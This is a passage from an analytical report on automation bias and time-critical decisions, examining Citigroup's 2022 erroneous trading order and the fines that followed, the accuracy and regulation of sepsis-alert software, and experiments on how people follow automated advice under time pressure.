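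The staff monitoring for such errors did not catch this one. The trading system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders in six seconds, but the team that normally handled them was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it were making calls and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later. The trader had discovered the mistake alone at 9.07 a.m., on a risk screen that showed a large and growing bet against European shares when it should have shown a bet on them rising.

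### Why a hard block differs from a warning

Citigroup's order system had two kinds of control. A soft block produced a warning that the trader could override, while a hard block cancelled the order with no option to override. Unlike a hard block, a soft block works only if the trader reads, understands and believes the warning.

The trader could dismiss every overridable warning in the window with a single click, so hundreds of warnings gave about as much protection as one. Separate warnings could have protected more. If a trader overrode a warning on a mistaken order half the time, two warnings shown at different moments and considered independently would let through a quarter of mistakes.

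A hard block must also apply to the right quantity. The London desk had a hard block on any single-share order above $2 billion, but none on a basket's total value. A basket of 349 shares, each just under that limit, could therefore have reached almost $698 billion without being blocked. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on total basket value since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped the entire order.

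A hard block also stops legitimate orders, which gives firms a reason to set its threshold high. When markets became volatile in March 2020, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5 to 15 per cent. It did not review the change until after the 2022 accident, and on the day of the accident this control suspended only eight orders. The PRA also found that traders using another Citigroup system could change a limit on trade size themselves, and had done so about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval.

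A kill switch, the last safeguard, lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. British rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have one, but somebody must first realise that the firm's own orders are the problem. Citigroup's order was active for roughly 14 minutes, and more than ten passed before the trader noticed anything wrong. Finding the order and cancelling it, which took several attempts, used up the other three and a half. At the average pace of about $100 million a minute, unwanted sales in that time came to about $350 million. A basket limit would have removed the need to cancel the order, though a faster switch would also have helped.

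### Penalising the firm for weak controls

The FCA fined Citigroup's trading company £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both regulators had reduced their fines by 30 per cent because the company settled.

The FCA's calculation began with £480.8 million, the revenue since May 2013 of the trading desks that used the order system. It took 15 per cent of this for the seriousness of the breach, then reduced the result by 45 per cent after weighing Citigroup's cooperation, its repairs and its earlier penalties, among other factors. With the settlement discount, this gives

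£480.8 million × 0.15 × 0.55 × 0.70 ≈ £27.8 million

The starting date falls in the month when New York got the basket limit that London lacked, so the FCA was assessing years without that protection as well as the morning of the order.

Under the rules that Citigroup broke, firms that trade by algorithm must have suitable limits and effective controls to keep mistaken orders out of the market. They must test their systems and monitor trading as it happens, and they remain responsible if they outsource the technology. A firm with weak controls breaks these rules regardless of who enters the order. The PRA expects firms to plan for typing errors and to have order systems that block them. Neither regulator named the trader. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the car's operator was convicted and Uber was not charged.

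This approach penalises the organisation that can fix the system, and so keeps the trader out of Elish's moral crumple zone. It works less well if a large company can treat fines as a routine cost. The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls from 2018, and in 2019 it fined several Citigroup companies, including this one, nearly £44 million for other control failures. Citigroup introduced the London basket limit within 11 days of the 2022 accident. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

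### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Since then, regulators have mostly clarified these duties rather than replaced them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Their compliance varied widely and some policies were out of date, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. The review introduced no new rules. The FCA has separately proposed moving technical rules for trading venues into its own handbook and adding guidance on outages, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* reports.

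The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, issued guidance on algorithmic trading in February 2026. It wanted the regulators to supervise pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing more consistently (ESMA, 2026). According to Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*, the guidance draws on a joint review in 2024 that followed the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. Citigroup's mistaken order had included shares in all four Nordic countries where prices fell.

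The EU guidance is not binding, but it sets out what supervisors expect. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that the EU's main trading rules do not explicitly mention AI. ESMA still expects firms' existing annual self-assessments to consider how AI affects their trading algorithms.

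## Hospital alerts: sepsis prediction and the US rule on urgent decisions

Like Citigroup's traders, hospital staff get more computer warnings than they can examine. Hundreds of American hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score is high. Clinicians decide whom to treat, with the software as an aid, and they usually have hours rather than seconds. In the best-known evaluation, from 2021, only about one alert in eight was right, and the software missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Newer models are more accurate, but most of their alerts are still false.

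### Why hours matter

In sepsis, the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. Patients die less often when they get fluids and antibiotics promptly, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Doctors can easily miss the early stages, because fever and a fast heart rate also occur in many milder conditions.

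*FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8 per cent. Estimates that high come from patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously. A 2017 study of emergency care in New York State, which also included less severe cases, found that the odds of death rose by about 4 per cent with each hour of delay. At that rate, a six-hour delay would raise a 15 per cent risk of death to about 18 per cent. Across thousands of patients, that would mean many more deaths, but a doctor still has time to examine a patient before prescribing.

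### How a model scores a patient

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each item in the record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an item such as temperature or heart rate, and each b is a number that the developers estimated from past patients. The score runs from 0 to 100. The software recalculates it every 15 minutes and sends an alert when it passes a threshold. The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can adjust this version using records of their own past patients.

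Either version can use only what somebody has entered in the record. A nurse may notice that a patient looks grey or answers more slowly than in the morning, but the software can't use that impression unless the nurse records it in a machine-readable form. It also has no result for a blood test that nobody has ordered. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians, who were concerned that AI would be insensitive to this kind of context.

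Missing tests are a particular problem for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores in a patient's first hour unless they have the result of a complete blood count, a routine test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that this left 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis patients, depending on the hospital system, without a reliable score before they met the criteria for sepsis.

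### How a model can learn from the doctor

The record also reflects what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who suspects a serious infection orders a blood culture or antibiotics, and Epic's first model used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, the score passes the threshold at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3 p.m. An evaluation that compares the alert with the formal criteria will credit the model with almost three hours' warning, although the doctor acted first.

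The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this problem. When researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, the model's accuracy was no better than a coin toss. A treatment order is still a sensible clue for estimating risk, and a score based on one might help a nurse who has just come on shift, but it has little value as an early warning to the doctor who gave the order.

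### The 2021 validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the first model's scores with what later happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospitalisations.

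The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC averages over every possible threshold, but a hospital uses only one. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) therefore recommends also reporting how many cases the model catches, and how many of its alerts are right, at the threshold clinicians would use.

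At the threshold in the 2021 study, the model flagged 33 per cent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and produced alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. In 1,000 hospitalisations, 70 patients would have sepsis and the model would flag 23 of them. It would also flag about 157 of the 930 patients without sepsis, or 17 per cent, so its specificity, the share of these patients it correctly does not flag, is 83 per cent. About one in eight of the roughly 180 alerts would be correct.

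In medical terms, the formula used earlier for Patriot's false alarms is

odds that an alert is right = prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

which here gives

7/93 × 0.33/0.17 ≈ 0.15

or about one correct alert for every seven false ones. The rarity of sepsis is only part of the explanation. The second fraction is about 1.9, so an alert did not even double the odds that a patient had sepsis.

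The alerts also added little to what doctors were already doing. Of the patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7 per cent) who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that the company's analysis was not wrong but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, and they are a poor guide to when an illness began. The researchers had the better argument, because an early warning system needs a definition of sepsis that reliably dates its onset.

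### TREWS and the evidence on deaths

In 2022, *Nature Medicine* published studies of a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Medical Device Network reports that the system detected 82 per cent of sepsis cases, and that patients were 18 per cent less likely to die in hospital when doctors responded to its alerts in time.

The comparison of death rates covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for severity, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 patients who received it.

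The researchers did not assign response times at random, though. Doctors may respond sooner on a well-staffed ward, or when a patient has no other illness that confuses the diagnosis, and such patients would do better anyway. Doctors may also respond sooner to the most severe cases because they are the most obvious, which would make fast responses look less effective. The researchers could adjust for the severity that staff had recorded, but not for unrecorded impressions. TREWS had flagged every patient in the comparison, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones and does not show how patients would have fared without the software. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system.

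Randomised trials give firmer evidence that alerts can help. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care with or without alerts from Epic's first model to doctors and pharmacists. The alerts cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In Saudi Arabia, Arabi and colleagues (2025) introduced an electronic sepsis alert on 45 hospital wards in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, those on wards with the alert were about 15 per cent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days.

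The Saudi alert used only breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. In Cleveland, a model that had performed badly in Michigan still sped up treatment once a pharmacist also received the alert. In both trials, how staff responded may have mattered as much as the prediction's accuracy.

### Evaluations in 2026

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the second model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had adjusted it to local patients. To compare results across the health systems, they chose a threshold for each one at which the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases that had a usable score.

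| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases with no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of the rest | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged in error | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria met | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
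| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores from after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Its warnings therefore depended much less on clinicians' suspicions.

A hospital could still be badly misled by another's results. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have missed many of the cases it caught at 14. The 60 per cent figure also leaves out patients with no reliable score. At Michigan the model caught about

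0.60 × 0.70 = 42 per cent

of all sepsis cases.

The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so clinicians' behaviour affected which alerts counted as correct. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as false if nobody treated the patient. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture that helped it count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which suggests this effect was small. They did not test whether the model saved lives.

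On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the flagging part of TREWS for sale. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces the summary submitted to the FDA, which describes a study of past records from 7,732 visits to four hospitals. That study is separate from the *Nature Medicine* research, to which Medical Device Network attributes the clearance.

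The device flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4 per cent. The company had aimed for the lower end of the margin of error to exceed 80 per cent, but it was 74.2 per cent. The FDA still cleared the device, based on its overall performance. Of 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, or 11.7 per cent. That is no higher than the rate for Epic's first model in Michigan, but the two rates are not directly comparable because one patient could receive several flags and only 3 per cent of the patients had sepsis, compared with 7 per cent in Michigan. Counting each visit once, about 19 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan's prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, that figure would be about 36 per cent.

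Company officials quoted by CIDRAP describe the device as the first of its kind to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The study in the FDA summary does not establish this, because it counted flags raised shortly after the onset of sepsis as correct. The device's 115 inputs also include orders for medication and consultations, which can reflect a doctor's existing suspicion.

### Alarm overload

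A single sepsis alert is nearly always worth checking before treatment. A bedside examination takes perhaps ten minutes, so the chance that the delay does harm (d in the gas-alarm rule) is tiny. Treating every flagged patient immediately would give most of them antibiotics they don't need, which can cause side effects and promote resistant bacteria.

That rule doesn't account for staff time, which many alerts together can use up. Based on the 2026 figures for Michigan, the model would flag about 51 new patients a day, about seven of whom would have sepsis. Spending ten minutes checking each patient would take eight and a half hours a day. The nurse who does those checks has less time for other patients, including those with sepsis whom the model missed.

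Repeated alerts add to staff workload. If a hospital uses the scores to predict sepsis within the next 12 hours and treats every score above the threshold as a separate alert, staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts for each true one. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first sharply reduces the number but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse screen patients at the bedside or discussing flagged patients at a team meeting.

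The number of alerts can also change without warning. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts from Epic's first model rose by 43 per cent in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. COVID-19 causes many of the same signs as sepsis, so the model flagged a much larger share of patients when staff had less time to check them.

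### When decision software counts as a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA (2026) guidance sets out. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions or offer recommendations. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

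For independent review, the FDA wants the clinician to know not only the score but also which data the software used, which items were missing, how the model reaches its results and how well it performed in tests. Someone choosing a long-term treatment has time to read all this. The FDA considers a clinician in an emergency "unlikely to have sufficient time", and adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, however well its makers explain it.

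In one of the FDA's examples, regulation depends on how soon the predicted event would occur. The FDA may choose not to enforce its device rules for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it as a device. Under the guidance, software that detects sepsis and sends an alarm is also a device.

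The FDA's reasoning fits sepsis less well than cardiac arrest. In the 2026 study, the median warning was between two and ten hours, which is long enough to read one patient's chart many times, but clinicians don't have time to read 50 charts. Whether anyone can review the alerts therefore depends on how many there are and how many staff are available, both of which a hospital partly controls. The FDA's conclusion is still reasonable, because if nobody at the bedside can examine the basis of an alert, somebody should examine the software before hospitals buy it.

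That protection depends on enforcement. If Medical Device Network is right that the April 2026 clearance was the first for a continuous AI sepsis monitor, Epic's models had been running in hundreds of hospitals for years without clearance. The guidance is not legally binding, although the statute behind it is.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, excluded software for urgent decisions under both the third and fourth criteria. Such software failed the third because the FDA thought that it directed clinicians' judgement instead of supporting it. The FDA also treated any risk score for a specific disease as failing the third criterion.

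Lawyers for software makers objected that the FDA had added conditions to the third criterion that do not appear in the statute (King & Spalding, *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, 2022). That was a fair reading, since the criterion refers only to supporting or providing recommendations and does not mention urgency.

In January 2026 the FDA stopped considering urgency under the third criterion and considered it only under the fourth. The first version of the guidance, dated 6 January, still contained a reference to the old rule, which an article in National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The FDA deleted the reference on 29 January. In a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that the FDA still considers urgency under the fourth criterion.

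Under the revision, the FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This helps makers of long-term risk calculators but not makers of sepsis alarms, which still fail the fourth criterion.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed and notes that the agency still has not defined "time critical". In the guidance's examples, a 24-hour prediction counts as urgent and a 90-day prediction does not, so a developer whose model predicts a week ahead has to guess whether it counts as urgent.

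### Malpractice: following or ignoring an alert

Malpractice, or professional negligence, is mainly a matter of state law in the United States, but a patient must generally prove that a clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused an injury. Courts have not developed a separate test for AI alerts, so an alert is one piece of evidence about what a competent clinician would have done.

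If a doctor follows a false alert and the patient has a severe allergic reaction to the antibiotic, the alert is not a complete defence. TREWS's instructions warn against using a flag as the sole basis for a decision, and a court would ask whether the doctor examined the patient and checked for allergies. But if the patient's condition justified antibiotics at the time, the treatment was not negligent merely because the patient turned out not to have sepsis.

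A doctor who ignores a correct alert is not automatically negligent either, because when seven alerts in eight are false, a competent doctor will reject most of them. Rejecting an alert after examining the patient is much easier to defend than dismissing it unread, particularly if the doctor recorded a reason. Staff who receive 50 alerts a day may dismiss alerts unread more often than they would admit.

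The patient must also prove that the delay caused the harm, which is difficult in sepsis. Suppose prompt treatment saves 80 per cent of similar patients and late treatment saves 70 per cent. Of every 100 patients treated late, 30 die, and 10 of those would have lived with prompt treatment. The chance that the delay caused any particular death is therefore one in three, but the traditional rule requires more than one in two. Some states allow damages for the lost chance of survival, so whether a missed alert leads to compensation can depend on the state.

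The law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that existing rules encourage doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, because customary care gives them the most protection in court. Customary care for sepsis includes giving antibiotics at the first serious suspicion, so fear of a lawsuit may lead doctors to treat flagged patients they think are well.

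*Advancing clinical decision support using lessons from outside of healthcare* (2012), a review of decision aids in other fields, recommends recording what a system advised, when users acted and which criteria justified the action, partly to protect users from liability. Such records could also be used against a nurse, for example by showing that she closed an alert in two seconds. But if they also show that she had closed 40 others that shift, nearly all of them false, they would support a claim against the hospital for choosing the threshold and leaving one person to deal with the resulting alerts.

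## Experiments on people using automated advice under time pressure

Experimenters can give people identical emergencies with and without an automated aid, make the aid wrong on purpose and set the time limit. This lets them count how often the same people follow the same aid and are right, and compare their decisions with those made without it. Accident investigators can do neither, and they usually examine automated advice only after someone has followed it with bad results. The experiments confirm that automation bias exists, but its size varies greatly between tasks, and time pressure does not always increase it.

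### False warnings in the flight simulator

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani tested airline crews in a simulated engine fire. An electronic checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the less damaged engine. Three-quarters of the crews with this checklist shut that engine down, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. In one scenario, a message announced an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although the pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough evidence by itself. About two-thirds later recalled at least one confirming sign that had never appeared, probably because they associated it with a real fire.

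A witness can sincerely remember a check that never happened, which is a problem for investigators who rely on interviews. During the event itself, people can also perceive something that is not happening. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) recount in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that five people aboard the USS Vincennes, each at a separate display, reported that the Iranian airliner was descending when it was climbing.

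Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable improves checking.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick on the effect of an automated aid. Eighty students flew a basic simulator, half with the aid and half with instruments alone. Sometimes the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed. Students with the aid responded to only 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students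 followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

The aid was still useful when it worked. *Automation*, a report from the same research programme, found that it modestly improved performance on all the other events. Whether it helped overall therefore depends on how often it failed. Let m be the share of events that the aid misses, and g the improvement in people's response rate on the events it catches. The aid does more good than harm if

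(1 − m)·g > m × 0.38

where 0.38 is the difference between 97 and 59 per cent. If g is two percentage points, the aid must miss fewer than one event in 20. This counts every event equally, and ignores the harm from wrong recommendations. If the events that the aid misses are also the dangerous ones, it has to be more reliable than that.

Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong directives as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong directive, but no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. This may be because a directive prompts people to check it, but they have no cue to look for an event when the aid is silent.

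### Whether time pressure increases reliance

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people depend more on automation under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Rice and colleagues (2008) for greater dependence and Rieger and Manzey (2022) for less. Psychologists have generally expected greater dependence, because people with less time can do less checking of their own.

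Rieger and Manzey asked people to screen X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, time pressure hurt their performance about as much as it did without an aid. When the advice came after their own inspection, time pressure no longer hurt their performance. In most conditions, though, people using the aid did worse than the aid would have done by itself, so they were overruling it too often.

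Part of the disagreement comes from treating reliance and bias as the same thing. Suppose an operator judges 85 per cent of cases correctly when given 30 seconds but only 65 per cent when given five seconds, and an automated aid is right in 80 per cent of cases. The operator should follow the aid more often when time is short. An experiment that records only how often people agreed with the aid cannot distinguish sensible reliance from automation bias.

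### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues measured both reliance and wrong decisions. They asked 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Doctors need this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. Participants first worked without help, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. For half the images they had a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

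To measure reliance, the researchers compared each final estimate (F) with the person's initial estimate (I) and the AI's advice (A):

reliance = |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. An estimate counted as automation bias when it started on the correct side of 25 per cent, the threshold for one kind of genetic test, and moved to the wrong side following the AI's advice.

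| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct calls changed to wrong ones | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure made people rely more on the AI, but they did not abandon more correct calls. This may be because very few estimates lie close enough to the threshold for such a small change in reliance to matter. For example, if a pathologist's own estimate is 20 per cent and the AI's is 30, raising reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 moves the final estimate from 24.8 to 25.4 per cent, which is just enough to cross the threshold.

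Rosbach and colleagues concluded from the larger errors in the last row that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak because each column has only 19 cases and the errors vary widely, so a difference of eight points could easily be chance. Also, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changed calls may reflect the ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart.

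The AI reduced the average error but was less helpful for the decision that the estimate was meant to inform. It led people to correct 29 wrong decisions but abandon 38 correct ones, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at average error.

### Whether slow checking is the explanation

Pathologists could check the AI's estimate in this task only by making their own, because counting the cells takes too long for routine work. A pathologist with ten seconds could do little more than average a quick impression with the AI's estimate. The reviews that Rosbach and colleagues cite also suggest that people follow automation more when its output is hard to verify.

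That cannot explain the engine-fire experiment, where the pilots had other instruments in front of them and could have checked the warning quickly. A ready-made answer may also discourage people from looking for one themselves. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested a similar idea in a simulated strike-planning task, in which people matched friendly units to enemy targets. Some had software that organised the relevant information, and others had software that recommended a match. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell more among people who had received a recommendation, particularly if the software was usually right.

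Each explanation is probably correct for different tasks, and they call for different remedies. A pathologist needs a faster way to verify the count, while the pilots needed a reason to look at instruments they already had.

### West Point cadets and the public

Armed forces are particularly interested in whether training reduces automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

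The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a visual guide. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, the public had an 18.2 per cent chance of following it and the cadets an 8.3 per cent chance.

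Military education may explain the difference, but so might skill at the task. In untimed practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. The cadets' advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which makes skill a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The difference may also reflect timing, since the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were widespread.

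Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as evidence that training did not reduce distrust of algorithms. But this figure probably overstates the distrust, because the analysis seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

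Cadets showed no clear sign of trusting AI more than people. They changed their answers after 6.5 per cent of AI recommendations and 6.1 per cent of human ones, a difference that could be chance. They paid more attention to the adviser's record, changing 8.5 per cent of answers when told it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. It is encouraging that they used this information, as operators should, but it makes an accurate description of a system's reliability important.

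### More reports, no faster decisions

Two experiments used a simulated military command task to test whether showing people more of the missing information helps. Participants read reports of where targets were on a map and sent units to capture them. Each report had a 50 per cent chance of being right, and wrong reports were off by one square.

More reports should have helped a great deal. If one report places a target at C7 and another places it at C9, the target must be at C8. Two identical reports are also better than one. Assuming that an error is equally likely in each of the four directions, the chance that both are right is ½ × ½, or ¼, and the chance that both made the same error is 4 × (⅛ × ⅛), or 1/16. Two matching reports are therefore right with probability

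¼ ÷ (¼ + 1/16) = 80 per cent

The researchers gave 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory one, five or nine reports per target. Average capture times were 19.1, 21.1 and 21.1 seconds, and the differences were not statistically significant. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly captured targets much faster with five or nine reports than with one. The extra reports were therefore useful, but people couldn't combine them while new targets appeared every 15 seconds. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small improvement, though not one as large as the program's.

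In a second experiment, 56 students worked in pairs, with one interpreting the reports and the other moving the units. Pairs were no faster when both partners could see each other's information. They also reported understanding the situation less well and trusting their partners less, possibly because they had started to second-guess each other.

The reports in this experiment came from two sources, one 90 per cent accurate and the other 10 per cent. Pairs took 13.2 seconds to capture a target without labels showing which source was better and 11.2 seconds with correct labels, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers swapped the labels, the time rose to 17.0 seconds, so false labels hurt performance more than correct ones helped. Something similar happened on the Gettysburg, where the watch wrongly believed that its identification equipment was working.

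Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) found a similar problem when people had to decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Participants did worst when they could request any or all of the forecast details. Citigroup's 711 warnings were an extreme case of giving people too much information.

### The Navy's display of evidence for and against

After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers first measured how well experienced officers performed with existing displays. Hutchins and colleagues report that six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, defended a simulated cruiser in four ambiguous scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Every scenario included 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention and many others in the background.

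The teams made an average of 14 serious errors and took only half of the actions their rules of engagement required. They forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, confused one contact with another, and sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. They had to remember and subtract numbers from the displays while attending to other contacts.

The programme then built a display meant to do that work for them. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a graph of each contact's past movements, an arrow showing whether it was climbing or descending, and a chart of the actions due against it. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, along with the assumptions behind that assessment. For example, an officer who wanted to treat an aircraft as hostile might see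 that this assumed it was carrying a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to look.

Eight expert teams each completed two scenarios with the new display and two without. With it, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, took more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats, and spent less time asking each other for basic data. They improved even though the officers had years of practice with the old displays and only a brief introduction to the new one.

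The results don't show how much the evidence panel contributed. The researchers could not test each part of the display separately, and the officers looked more often at the movement graph, the action chart and a summary of each contact than at the panel. They rated the panel highly for preventing attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but mainly when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. Morrison and colleagues did not report whether teams with the display shot at fewer harmless aircraft, the error that had prompted the research.

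The findings from the TADMUS display and the map experiment are compatible. The Navy's researchers mostly rearranged data that the ship already had, so that officers could see a change in altitude without calculating it. In the map experiment, readers had to combine the extra reports themselves. A time-critical display should therefore do the arithmetic for operators before it adds more numbers, while still letting them inspect the evidence behind the result.

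### Explanations and forced delays

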